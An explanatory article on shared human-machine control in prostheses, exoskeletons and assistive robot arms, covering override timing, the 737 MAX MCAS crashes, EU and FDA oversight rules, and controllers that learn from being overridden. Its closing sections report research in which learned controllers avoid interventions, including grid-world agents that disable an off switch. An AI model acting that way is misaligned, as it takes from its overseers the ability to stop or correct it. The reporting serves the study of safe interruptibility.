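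Trout and colleagues first tried a fixed average of the user's and the machine's finger positions, but it didn't work well across tasks. Suppose 0 is fully open, 1 is fully closed and the two positions are weighted equally. If the machine's target is 0.5, a user who wants 0.6 has to ask for 0.7. If the machine's target is 0.8, even a command to close fully moves the finger only to 0.9, so the user can't squeeze as hard as the hand allows. Some earlier hands instead switched control between the user and the machine. In one, described in EPFL's *A smart artificial hand for amputees merges user and robotic control*, the software closed the fingers once an object touched the hand's sensors. Trout and colleagues criticise an earlier design of this kind for gripping every object with the same force.

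Their own rule changes what the user's command means. When no object is near, the finger goes wherever the user wants. When the sensors detect one, the machine brings the finger to the contact position c, and the user's closing command h, from 0 to 1, covers only the remaining range. In simplified form:

finger position = c + (1 − c)·h

If contact comes at 0.75, a command of 0.4 moves the finger to 0.85. An accidental change of 0.1 in the command moves it by only 0.025, which makes the user's control four times as precise. The real rule is also curved, so small commands move the finger even less near the point of contact, but a full command still closes the hand completely.

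Nature Asia's *Shared control boosts dexterity in bionic hands* (2025) describes tests with nine people with intact limbs and four with amputations below the elbow. Those with intact limbs moved a fragile block without breaking it and held a ball. Those with amputations held a block while trying to keep the force below 15 newtons. Shared control made grips more precise and more secure. To measure mental effort, the researchers had participants press a button whenever they felt a vibration during the task. With shared control, people with intact limbs responded 60 milliseconds faster while holding the ball, and people with amputations responded 120 milliseconds faster while holding the block.

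One reviewer considered a 60-millisecond gain weak evidence of reduced effort. Trout and colleagues replied that people responded in about 250 milliseconds when they had nothing else to do, so the gain was large relative to the delay the task added. They also compared the 120-millisecond gain with the difference between using a car radio while parked and while driving. These comparisons make the effect seem more plausible, but they can't show whether a user would notice it after a day with the hand.

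In the most lifelike test, one participant with an amputation tried to lift a disposable cup that breaks at about 7 newtons, mime a sip and put it back. The participant failed all six attempts without help, crushing the cup five times and dropping it twice, but succeeded in four of six with shared control. Trout says in WBHM's *Amputees often feel disconnected from their bionic hands* that participants could grasp the cup "very reliably" with help, but the published count covers only this one person.

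### What the user can overrule

Trout and colleagues say that the user is always in control of the hand, but also that neither the user nor the machine ever controls it completely. Both statements are partly true. The user alone decides how hard to squeeze, because the machine stops at light contact. The user can also open the hand at any time, but this takes more effort than usual while the sensors detect an object. Relaxing isn't enough, because the machine holds the fingers where they touch the object.

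This rarely matters when someone reaches for a cup, since they want their fingers to touch it. It could matter more when they unscrew a bottle cap, which one reviewer raised because the fingers have to keep adjusting their position and force. If the user lifts a finger slightly to get a new hold, it might go straight back to the cap. Trout and colleagues left such tasks for future research.

Another reviewer worried that shared control would make learning harder. People normally use what they feel during a grasp to improve the next one. With shared control, the finger's movement also depends on the machine's contribution, a "hidden" variable that the user has to account for. The same muscle command moves the finger only a quarter as far when contact comes at 0.75 as it does in empty space. Users can see the object but not exactly when the sensors detect it. In Cain and colleagues' terms,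 the brain can no longer predict what the device will do from the user's own command.

In reply, Trout and colleagues compared the first and second halves of their experiments. Performance with shared control did not improve significantly on any task, but people got better at moving the fragile block without help. The researchers suggest that lower mental effort might make learning easier, but agree that only a longer study can settle the question. Shared control may have been so easy that there was little to learn, or the machine's hidden contribution may have prevented learning. If people keep improving without help, the advantage of shared control could shrink.

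A prosthesis can instead make it obvious whether the user or the machine is in control. The gripper in *Haptic shared control improves neural efficiency during myoelectric prosthesis use* (Thomas, Miller and colleagues, 2023) copies the user's grip force. The user first lifts an object under manual control for one second, while a vibration on the upper arm indicates how hard the gripper is squeezing. A blue light then comes on, and from that point the user can briefly tense the muscles that bend the wrist to make the gripper close by itself to the same force. Tensing the opposite muscles cancels the closing. The automation turns off if the user presses the lighted button or drops or breaks the object, and a pulsed vibration confirms the change.

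Thirty people without amputations lifted a brittle object with the gripper. One group used manual control, another used manual control with vibration, and the third used the full system. Only the full system combined good performance with low mental effort, which the researchers measured from blood oxygen levels at the front of the brain. The design gives the user several clear overrides and no hidden blending of human and machine commands. But it repeats one stored force, so the user has to return to manual control for an object that needs a different grip. It also measured force with a sensor inside the test object, and an ordinary cup has no such sensor.

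### Neural networks behind a few gait features

Neural networks can adapt an exoskeleton to how its wearer walks. In *Exoskeleton robotics* (2026), a short review, Zheng, Ramli and Zhang list the remaining obstacles: these controllers need a lot of data, may not carry over to new users or tasks, and must learn safely and respond reliably in real time. They consider controllers based on explicit models of the body easier to interpret and check, but less able to handle fatigue or differences between people. For safety-critical uses, they expect shared control to be more practical than full autonomy.

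How much a wearer can still understand depends on what the network does. In another ExoBoot study described by Hybart and Ferris, a network only estimated how far through the stride the wearer was, and a fixed rule placed the peak torque 84% of the way through the time the foot spent on the ground. This addresses the timing problem of the torque curve while keeping the curve readable. Energy use fell by 5.2% as people walked at continually changing speeds. The network in Trout and colleagues' hand also only estimates a distance, and a short formula determines how that estimate is used.

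Vianello and colleagues gave networks a larger role in a hip and knee exoskeleton, but put a few readable numbers in the middle:

1. One set of networks reads the last 300 milliseconds of sensor data and estimates features of the current step: its length, its height (as on stairs), its speed, how high the foot clears the ground and how far through the stride each leg is.
2. A therapist can change any of these features on a screen.
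3. A second set of networks turns the features into target angles and speeds for the hips and knees, and virtual springs pull the joints towards them.

Therapists think in terms of step length and foot clearance, not spring stiffness at the knee, so they can ask for a higher step without knowing how the joints should produce it. The system also no longer needs someone to signal upcoming stairs with a remote.

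The controller also pushes less when it is unsure. The researchers trained six versions of each network on data from different groups of people, and used the disagreement between them, σ, to set the stiffness:

K = K_max·(1 − σ/σ_max)

where σ_max is the largest disagreement they found in their validation data. At the knee, K_max is 60 newton-metres per radian. If the knee is 10° from its target, the spring pulls with about 10 newton-metres when the networks agree and 5 when their disagreement is half the maximum. The state machine in the kitchen example bent the knee with full force because it had no measure of doubt. Disagreement is an imperfect warning, however, because all six networks learned from the same small pool of healthy people and could make the same mistake about someone with an unusual gait.

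The evidence is preliminary. Nine healthy people provided the training data, and two others tested the exoskeleton on a treadmill and on stairs. Their leg movements changed with the selected features, and the forces between leg and machine suggested that the exoskeleton was helping, more clearly at the hip than at the knee. The estimates of foot clearance were wrong by 2.7 centimetres on average, which is a large error if a therapist wants to raise a patient's foot by two centimetres. The second set of networks accounted for only about two thirds of the variation in joint movement, so people can walk in quite different ways with the same features.

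Editing a feature also shifts control from the wearer to the therapist. Without edits, the wearer can lengthen a step by starting to take a longer one, because the networks estimate the new length and the targets follow. Once the therapist has fixed the length, the target no longer follows the wearer's step length, so a wearer who shortens a step to avoid a puddle has to work against the springs. That may be good exercise in a clinic, where a therapist is watching and can change the setting, but someone walking home alone would need a way to cancel the edit themselves.

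## Do people correct the controller when they should, and in time?

A cancel button or joystick protects people only if they use it in time. While the machine keeps moving, the user must notice what it is doing, judge that it is wrong, reach the control, use it, and wait for the machine to respond.

### A time budget for the two cups

Suppose the two cups stand 20 centimetres apart and 60 centimetres in front of the robot's hand. The user wants the left cup, but the arm heads straight for the right one at 20 centimetres a second. It will travel 61 centimetres and arrive in about three seconds.

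For most of that time, a reach for one cup looks much like a reach for the other. Under Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, with 5 centimetres as the unit of distance, an observer becomes 80% sure of the target only after the hand has travelled 44 centimetres. A user who relies on the motion alone then has 17 centimetres left in which to intervene.

People also need time to react. Trout and colleagues' figure of 0.25 seconds for responding to a vibration comes from people who had nothing else to do, so a user who has to decide which way to push will probably take longer. The other figures in this calculation are assumptions: half a second to move a resting hand back to the stick, 0.2 seconds before the controller responds, and braking at 50 centimetres per second squared.

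| Step | Distance at 20 cm/s | Distance at 10 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the wrong cup | 44 cm | 44 cm |
| React | 5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Get a hand back to the stick | 10 cm | 5 cm |
| Wait for the controller | 4 cm | 2 cm |
| Brake | 4 cm | 1 cm |
| Total | 67 cm | 54.5 cm |

At full speed, the arm hits the cup before it begins to brake, but if the user already has a hand on the stick, it stops about 4 centimetres short. At half speed, it stops about 6 centimetres short even if the user's hand was resting. The observer in the formula needs to see the same length of path at any speed, but a slower arm travels less during each later step. Showing the controller's guess on a display at the start would save more distance than any of these changes, because the arm covers most of the reach before the user recognises that it is heading for the wrong cup.

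### Sixty people and an arm that made mistakes

Participants in the experiment by Wang and colleagues had much more time, and typically corrected the arm more than 13 seconds into its motion. The less competent robot was set to fail in three quarters of its trials, and the more competent one in a quarter. In half of the planned failures the arm went to a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half it missed the holes. To keep people motivated, the researchers promised extra pay for each success, and afterwards paid everyone the maximum.

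| | Less competent robot | More competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Needed corrections that people missed | 11% | 3% |
| Sound motions that people corrected | 2% | 10% |
| Path remaining at correction, direct motion | 5% | 14% |
| Path remaining at correction, legible motion | 4% | 16% |

People missed fewer of the better robot's errors, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and therefore miss more. The researchers suggest that people held the better robot to a higher standard and gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt until it was clearly about to fail. Even after practice, in the last 32 trials, people missed 8% of needed corrections with the worse robot and 1% with the better one.

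Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying such decisions, separates how well people can tell errors from sound motion and how readily they act. Its measure of the first is

d′ = z(share of errors corrected) − z(share of sound motions corrected)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. With the average rates from the experiment, d′ is 1.21 + 2.05 = 3.26 for the less competent robot and 1.91 + 1.29 = 3.20 for the more competent one. By this rough calculation, people could recognise errors about equally well in both groups but were more reluctant to act on them with the worse robot. This is a poor way to supervise a robot that fails three times in four.

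With the cups, a user who waited until 5% of the 61-centimetre path remained would intervene too late. The hand would be 3 centimetres from the cup and would reach it in 0.15 seconds, before even the fastest reaction could take effect.

The published numbers contradict one another, however. Thirty people supervised the less competent robot through 1,440 planned failures and 480 planned successes. If they had missed 11% of the failures and interrupted 2% of the successes, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, but the published count is 1,411. Missing 3% of the failures would give 1,409. For the other thirty people, the rates would give about 610 corrections, but the published count is 539.

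Wang and colleagues also report that planned failures made up 4% of uncorrected trials for the worse robot and 7% for the better one, but the rates in the table imply about 26% and 1%. Most of these mismatches would disappear if the two groups' labels had been swapped for both measures. People would then have missed more errors by the better robot, as the researchers originally expected. Checking for a swap would require the raw data, so the finding about missed corrections is weaker evidence than its tiny p-value suggests.

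The timing results also have problems. The averages include corrections of motions that needed none, which were more common with the better robot and may have come earlier. The statistical tests also treat 1,950 corrections from 60 people as if each came from a different person. The researchers acknowledge that this may make the results look more certain than they are.

The lack of a significant effect of motion style on accuracy is also weak evidence that style doesn't matter, because only 20 people saw each style. Individuals varied so much that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more between two styles' rates of missed corrections. People missed about 7% of needed corrections on average, so the experiment probably wouldn't have detected the effect of even a style that halved the misses.

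Legible motion also had little chance to help in this task. People knew which hole was right and could wait until the arm was almost above the wrong one. Half of the failures were near misses around the correct hole, which legible motion does little to reveal. The null result is therefore evidence that legible motion doesn't greatly improve supervision when people have plenty of time, but it can't show that legibility would be useless in a three-second reach.

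### Watching a machine that is usually right

People may wait for an obvious failure before they intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a mobile robot and could take over from it. Novices relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping or failing to make progress, while one experienced participant stepped in because the robot's route was inefficient. Some novices learned to intervene sooner. A novice would see none of these signs in an arm that moves smoothly towards the wrong cup.

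Attention also declines when a machine rarely fails. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this complacency in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), its guidance on devices that regulate the body automatically, such as insulin pumps. Complacent users check a device less often or less carefully because they no longer suspect errors. The FDA also warns of skill degradation, in which people lose the ability to do what the machine now does for them. A user might then notice in time that the machine is reaching for the wrong cup, but steer too clumsily to reach the right one.

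A controller can also hide a problem by compensating for it. The FDA is concerned that a device may keep a patient's readings steady by changing the treatment, so no alarm sounds while the patient gets worse. Similarly, a robotic arm could correct for a slipping joint until it reached its limit. The user would then have to take over an arm that was hard to control, after seeing only smooth motion.

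Mode confusion is a failure at the judging step. The user notices the motion but is wrong about what the machine is doing or what the controls now do. Jaco users have this problem when they forget which mode the arm is in. It is more likely when the controller automatically changes what a push on the controls does. The FDA recommends showing the current mode and signalling every mode change.

Most research on taking over from automation concerns cars. In Level 2 automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car requests it. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations, when they had no handheld device or visual task, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment. They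 were also faster when the car requested the takeover by sound or vibration than when it did so only visually or not at all. Age had no consistent effect.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* is another meta-analysis, covering 51 studies. Alerts were associated with 64.7% shorter takeover times, and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, with 14.8% shorter times. A 64.7% reduction would shorten a four-second takeover to 1.4 seconds.

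These benefits depend on the machine detecting that it needs help. A car can sound an alert when it can no longer detect the lane markings, but an arm that has inferred the wrong cup with high confidence detects no fault. The user has to notice the mistake without an alert, so takeover times measured after an alert underestimate how long people take to correct this kind of error. SARI's familiarity score could trigger an alert in some unfamiliar tasks, but not when the arm misidentifies a new goal as an old one.

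Average takeover times also hide the slow responses that cause accidents. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of slides on the 129-study analysis, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that some individuals could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers. The analysis found that takeover times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer. If a user with an average response time stops the arm 4 centimetres short of the cup, many slower users will hit it.

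### An override that existed and failed

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an override can fail even when trained people know that something is wrong. Its automatic system, MCAS, followed a fixed rule, not one learned from data. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes two ways to override it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. They could also disconnect the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches.

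On 29 October 2018, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS, an automatic flight control function, pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew reversed it. This later happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They also countered several movements, but then noticed the pattern and used the cutout switches to turn off the motor that MCAS was driving. When the captain turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again and the crew landed safely.

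The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also used the cutout switches, on 10 March 2019. According to The Seattle Times, the first officer called for them 35 seconds after MCAS took over. But the stabiliser was still tilted, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard on the controls to hold the aircraft level. The cutout had also disconnected the electric switches for correcting the tilt. That left a hand-operated wheel, which strong airflow over the tail can make very hard to turn. The Air Current's *Vestigal design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations* describes a simulator session in which a first officer could barely move it.

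About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric movements, which suggests that the crew had restored power to the motor. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. All 157 people on board died.

The switches on the control wheel and the takeover mode that Zhou and colleagues tested on a robot arm both return control to the machine when the person stops giving commands, even if the cause of the error remains. The cutout switches had a lasting effect, but they left the pilots with less help than before to recover from the aircraft's dangerous position. A wheelchair user would face a similar problem if the controller pressed the robot's hand against the table and the override worked only in a mode that could not raise the hand.

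Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but under easier conditions. It moved the stabiliser as MCAS would without simulating the faulty sensor that might set it off, so the pilots didn't experience the vibrating control column or the warnings about speed and altitude that the same fault caused on the real flights. Boeing assumed, in line with federal guidance, that pilots would recognise the movement and respond immediately. The NTSB asked regulators to make Boeing reconsider assessments that relied on this assumption, and called for a standard way to test such assumptions.

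The NTSB's report did not analyse whether the pilots had made mistakes. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* lists contributing factors including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, Boeing's failure to evaluate all the alerts that could accompany the fault, and the failure of extra guidance issued after the first crash to prevent the second. Such guidance can help people judge what is wrong, but it doesn't reduce the force needed to turn a stiff wheel.

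### Keeping a hand on the control

Haptic shared control lets the user feel the controller's output. Usually, a motor pushes the joystick towards the position the controller selects, and the machine follows the stick's actual position. Lane-keeping systems that nudge a car's steering wheel work similarly. The term also covers other designs, such as the prosthesis that Thomas and colleagues built.

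Suppose the stick runs from −1 (fully left) to 1 (fully right), and the controller prefers position x_c. If the motor acts like a spring with stiffness K, and the user pushes left with force F, the stick settles at

x = x_c − F/K

Suppose the controller pulls the stick towards 1 with a stiffness K of 2 newtons per unit, ignoring the stick's own return spring. A user who pushes left with 1.5 newtons moves the stick only to 0.25, and the hand keeps moving towards the right cup at quarter speed. A push of 2 newtons stops the hand, and a push of 4 newtons sends it left at full speed. Whether the user can override the controller therefore depends on their strength. A designer can protect the user's ability to override by capping the motor's force. With a cap of 1 newton, a steady push of 1.5 newtons would move the stick all the way left.

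This arrangement could shorten several steps of the time budget. The user feels a pull to the right as soon as the controller commands it, without interpreting the path, and already has a hand on the stick. The stick's position is the command, so no blend is hidden from the user. A user who notices the pull late can push harder, without learning a separate procedure for taking over.

Users can stop paying attention even with a hand on the stick. After weeks of correct guesses by the controller, a user may relax, let the stick move their hand, and fail to resist when the controller is wrong. Letting go doesn't stop the robot arm unless the designer adds a sensor that detects the release and pauses the arm. The method also works badly for some disabled users. A person with weak hands may be unable to resist even a small force, a person with little feeling in their hands may not notice it, and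 a spasm would override the controller by accident.

### How to test an override

Testers can make the arm choose the wrong cup at moments the user can't predict, and measure what happens at each step. Several measures are necessary because a good result on one can hide a bad result on another:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Success rate | How often the user prevents the wrong outcome after trying to override |
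| Delay | Time from the first wrong movement to the user's action, and from there to the machine's response |
| Force | The push needed in the worst position, compared with what the weakest intended user can manage |
| Missed interventions | Share of errors the user lets pass |
| Needless interventions | Share of sound motions the user interrupts |

Unnecessary stops should be counted as well as missed errors, because a user who stops every reach will miss no errors but will never get a cup. Reports of delay should include the slow responses as well as the average, since the slowest 5% may account for most of the spills. The quality of the correction should also be measured, because a user can grab the stick quickly and knock over the sugar bowl. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Standardized Metrics for Measuring Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, separated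 measures of takeover time from measures of takeover quality. They excluded 21 of the 107 papers they read in full because those papers had no objective measure of quality.

Tests also have to start in situations created by the controller's mistakes and continue after the user lets go. An override that works in open space may fail when the arm is pressing against the table or the user's chest. If the arm returns to the wrong cup each time the user releases the stick, testers should count how many times the user has to repeat the override. Tests should also include the distractions, alarms and fatigue of ordinary use, which Boeing's simulator tests lacked.

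A small test can't show that failures are rare. If users override the arm in all 20 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 successes in a row, and more if many of the attempts come from the same people.

Errors must also be rare for the test to measure complacency. If the arm chooses wrongly once in 50 reaches, collecting 300 errors takes 15,000 reaches. Testers can measure delay and force with fewer reaches by planting many errors, but they need records from long-term use to learn whether people still notice a mistake after the arm has worked well for weeks.

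### What the rules require

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classifies as high-risk. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, and interpret its output. The article also covers the dangers of over-reliance. Overseers must be able to override the system, and to stop it with a button or similar means that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A plain power switch might not be enough for the Jaco arm, which falls when it loses power.

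These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, including medical devices. Models on the market by then will remain exempt until their design changes significantly, so makers of learned controllers may have to decide whether an update counts as a significant change.

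An assistive arm may also fall outside Article 14. AI in a product is high-risk only if it is the product itself or a safety component, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. Manufacturers can certify many low-risk medical devices themselves, without an outside assessment. Under the 2026 regulation, assisting the user is not in itself a safety function, but a component counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people. Makers of shared-control arms could therefore disagree with regulators over whether the AI in an arm is a safety component. For machinery, the Commission has to write corresponding requirements into a separate law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

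The FDA's guidance is not binding and does not cover robotic arms, but its advice on testing is more specific. When a device relies on the user to respond to a fault, manufacturers should consider the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and verify that users can do what the design requires. The device should not hinder a safe takeover, and it should indicate why it changed modes.

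Neither Article 14 nor the guidance sets a maximum delay, force or rate of missed interventions. The guidance also gives no specific advice on testing learned controllers, and the agency asks manufacturers to discuss their plans with it. The guidance recommends that devices log mode switches and clinicians' interventions. A similar log on a robotic arm could show how often users intervene at home and whether they respond more slowly as they come to trust the arm.

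## What happens when the controller learns from being overridden?

A log of interventions can also serve as training data. If the user pushes the arm away from the right-hand cup every morning, a controller that learns from the pushes should eventually go left without help. But a push alone doesn't show why the user intervened. A program can copy what the person did after taking over, infer which feature of the task they care about, or treat the takeover as a sign that the arm's earlier movements were wrong.

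### Copying the correction

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, describe a way of copying that robot researchers still use:

1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Let it drive while a person watches. The person takes over when they think the machine is in danger, and keeps full control until they hand it back.
3. Record the person's actions during the takeovers, and no others.
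4. Add these to the demonstrations, retrain the policy and go back to step 2.

An older method, DAgger, could switch control between person and program at random from one moment to the next. People steer by how the machine responds, so the switching felt like a lag and could change how they drove. In a driving simulator, policies trained by letting a person take over without interruption learned faster and more steadily to stay on the road and avoid parked cars. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method doesn't suit tasks where people can't quickly spot and respond to danger. A three-second reach for a cup may be one of those tasks.

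Copying also ignores what happened before the takeover. Suppose the user always grabs the stick when the hand is 40 centimetres into its reach and pulls it left. The recordings only cover what to do from that point on, so the arm may learn to set off towards the wrong cup and then swerve. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes this as learning to correct mistakes instead of avoiding them.

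It may not be worth training the controller on everything a person does during a takeover. The training method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, filters out hesitation and abrupt movements around the moment a person takes control. *AutoIntervene* (2026) adds that when people hand back control late, they also record motion the controller can already handle, which dilutes the correction. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes protective withdrawals from demonstrations of how to recover. For example, a user who yanks a feeding arm away from their face protects themselves but doesn't show the arm how to feed them.

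Even deliberate corrections can be poor examples. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot as it learned three tasks, and scored the people's actions using separately trained reference policies. The corrections scored lower than complete human demonstrations. The robot's final policies also favoured different actions from the people's, perhaps partly because the tasks had several equally good solutions, such as gripping an object from the left or the right.

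### An arm that updates after every use

*Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes ILSA, a system that edits users' corrections before learning to copy them. A neural network combines the user's joystick command with the state of the task and proposes a motion for the robot arm. If the proposed direction differs from the user's by more than 60 degrees, the arm pauses briefly. If the user keeps pushing the same way, the arm follows their command exactly.

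This override would be hard to trigger in the two-cup example, because the directions to the cups differ by only 19 degrees at the start. If the network kept heading for the right-hand cup, pointing the stick straight at the left-hand one would not trigger the override, and the user would have to push sharply sideways.

After each use, ILSA removes the network's mistake and the user's recovery from the recording and replaces them with a straight line from where the network's last stretch of motion began to where the user handed back control. This assumes that the user would have preferred the straight line, which isn't always true. Suppose the hand sets off towards a sugar bowl 30 centimetres ahead, and the user steers around it. The line passes the bowl if the user hands back control beside it, but goes through the bowl if they wait until the hand is directly behind it.

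Twenty people with no experience operating robots tested the system on a real arm. They poured cereal from a cup that stood under a shelf, and put a pill bottle into a drawer that was in the way. The network's initial training had not covered either obstacle. Everyone used ordinary joystick control. Ten people also used ILSA, and the other ten used a version of ILSA that never updated. Each person did each task four times with each of their two methods.

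With ILSA, the average time for the cereal task fell from 92 seconds to 48, and for the pill-bottle task from 82 to 53. By the fourth attempt, ILSA was significantly faster than the version without updates, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Averaged over all four attempts, ILSA took 13% less time than joystick control on the cereal task and 51% less on the pill-bottle task. People felt significantly more in control with ILSA than with the joystick on the pill-bottle task but not on the cereal task. Four attempts at the same task can't show what happens after months of updates across many tasks.

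### Which feature did the push mean to change?

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use a push to work out what the person cares about. Their robot scores each possible path by adding up features, such as how close the cup stays to the table, each multiplied by a weight. It follows the path with the highest score. When someone pushes the arm, the program bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping both ends fixed, and assumes that the person prefers the bent path. It then updates each weight:

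new weight = old weight + α·(feature on the bent path − feature on the planned path)

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose α is 0.5 and the user pushes the arm down because it is carrying a cup too high. The push also tilts the cup slightly:

| | Closeness to the table | Uprightness of the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Bent path | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Old weight | 0 | 0.5 |
| New weight if every feature updates | 0.2 | 0.4 |
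| New weight if only one feature updates | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Updating every weight teaches the robot to carry the cup lower, but also to give less priority to avoiding spills. The proposed remedy is to update only the weight of the feature that changed most, here the closeness to the table. This works if the biggest change is the intended one. If the push had increased closeness by 0.1 and reduced uprightness by 0.3, the robot would have learned only that keeping the cup upright matters less.

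The researchers tested both rules with twelve people who corrected a Jaco arm by hand. When the height and the cup's angle both needed correcting, updating one feature at a time produced more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, updating one feature at a time protected the cup's angle better but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people felt they had less to undo. Their ratings may have been influenced, though, because the participants knew which rule they were using.

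Because this method learns only a few familiar numbers, a designer could display them and let the user reverse a bad update. But the designer has to list the features in advance. If the user pushes the arm because it passes too close to their face, and no listed feature covers that, the program will attribute the push to a different feature.

### Adding a reason to a takeover

A correction may also be right in one place and wrong elsewhere. If a user lowers the cup to get it under a lamp, a robot that learns a weight on height may carry every cup low. A robot that copies the motion may fail to lower the cup at the lamp's new position after someone moves the lamp.

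In *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), the person explains the takeover in words, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model, which processes images and text, turns the explanation and the recorded motion into a short program. One part of the program determines when the correction applies, and another scores how badly a motion violates it. The system then checks against the recordings that the program activates before the takeover and gives the robot's behaviour at that point a worse score than the person's correction. If the program fails, the model revises it.

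In the method that uses reasons, corrections don't change the vision-language-action model that moves the robot. When a correction applies, the model proposes several short motions, and the system chooses the one with the best predicted score. In three simulated kitchen tasks, with five to eight corrections each, retraining the model on copied corrections helped when the robot started from the same position as before, but not in new positions or kitchens. The method that uses reasons worked in all three conditions. On a coffee-mug task, it reached 84% success after eight corrections. Copying reached 28%, but the paper is inconsistent about how many corrections that took.

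On a real robot, the method with reasons completed 61% of the steps in its tasks on average, compared with 35% for the next-best method. In another test, the team learned a rule from one correction and then steered the simulated robot towards the same collision in ten new scenes. The rule prevented all ten collisions, though with so few trials the true failure rate could be as high as 26%.

A person can explain an override after the danger has passed, so explaining it needn't slow it down. But the tests on recordings can't prove that the program captured what the person meant, and the system can't recover if none of the proposed motions would help.

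### Treating the takeover as a complaint

A program can also ignore what the person did and learn only from the fact that they intervened. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method called RLIF treats the start of each intervention as a negative reward. The person's correction doesn't have to be good, because the program learns to avoid whatever led to the intervention.

A controller can learn to avoid interventions without learning to do its task. Pronovost and colleagues simulated a spacecraft with a supervisor that intervened only when the craft descended too fast near the ground. The controller trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. Similarly, a robot arm could avoid reaching for the wrong cup by never reaching for any cup. The researchers instead penalised interventions while keeping the new policy close to the original one, which already contained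 some information about how to land. This version landed successfully, but they tested it only with simulated supervisors, and it needs a useful policy to start from.

The program also has to identify which behaviour led to the override. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. People intervened when the robot had stopped making progress over a longer stretch. In the two-cup example, a user with a hand on the stick pushes back about two and a half seconds after the arm sets off for the wrong cup. If the program penalises only the last half-second before the override, it will discourage a good approach movement without correcting the choice of cup.

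Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections by 120 people who had supervised a robot arm, using the content and the timing of the corrections separately. One program learned from comparisons between each corrected motion and the motion it replaced, and was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal. Another was based on the assumption that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse up to the moment of intervention. It was better at predicting when people would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds. A program that combined the two approaches did well at both tasks, but the researchers have not yet used it to control a robot.

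Some methods also learn from moments when nobody intervenes. But people in Wang and colleagues' shape-sorting experiment let some errors pass, and a user may fail to intervene because they are looking away or can't reach the stick. If the controller treats a lack of intervention as approval, each missed error makes the same error more likely. As the arm improves and the user checks it less often, a lack of intervention becomes weaker evidence of approval.

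### Could a controller learn to avoid the override?

Suppose a controller can reach a cup by a quick route worth 10 points. Half the time, the user overrides it on the way and the result is worth only 4. Another route is worth 8, and the user never overrides it. A learner that counts overrides values the quick route at

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

and chooses the other route. A learner that values each situation by its own best action still sees 10, so it keeps taking the quick route and leaves the override alone.

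The user may never override the other route because they like it or because a cereal box blocks their view of the hand, and the calculation is the same in both cases.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out which learning methods behave in which way. They built on a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which showed that a common method called Q-learning ignores interruptions. Q-learning estimates the value of an action a in state s from the reward R and the best action available in the next state s′:

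Q(s, a) = R + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

Here γ makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum is over all possible next actions a′. The user's habits don't appear in this formula. Another method, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of one next action. Sarsa uses the 7 if that action is the one the machine actually took, including any override. If the update instead uses the action the program would have chosen, it doesn't account for overrides either.

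Langlois and Everitt tested these methods in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the program from reaching its goal unless it first disabled an off switch. In the other, drinking whisky earned a small reward but made most later moves random:

| Learning method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with the program's own next action | No | Yes |
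| Sarsa with the action actually taken | Yes | No |
| Trying many policies and keeping the highest scorers | Yes | No |

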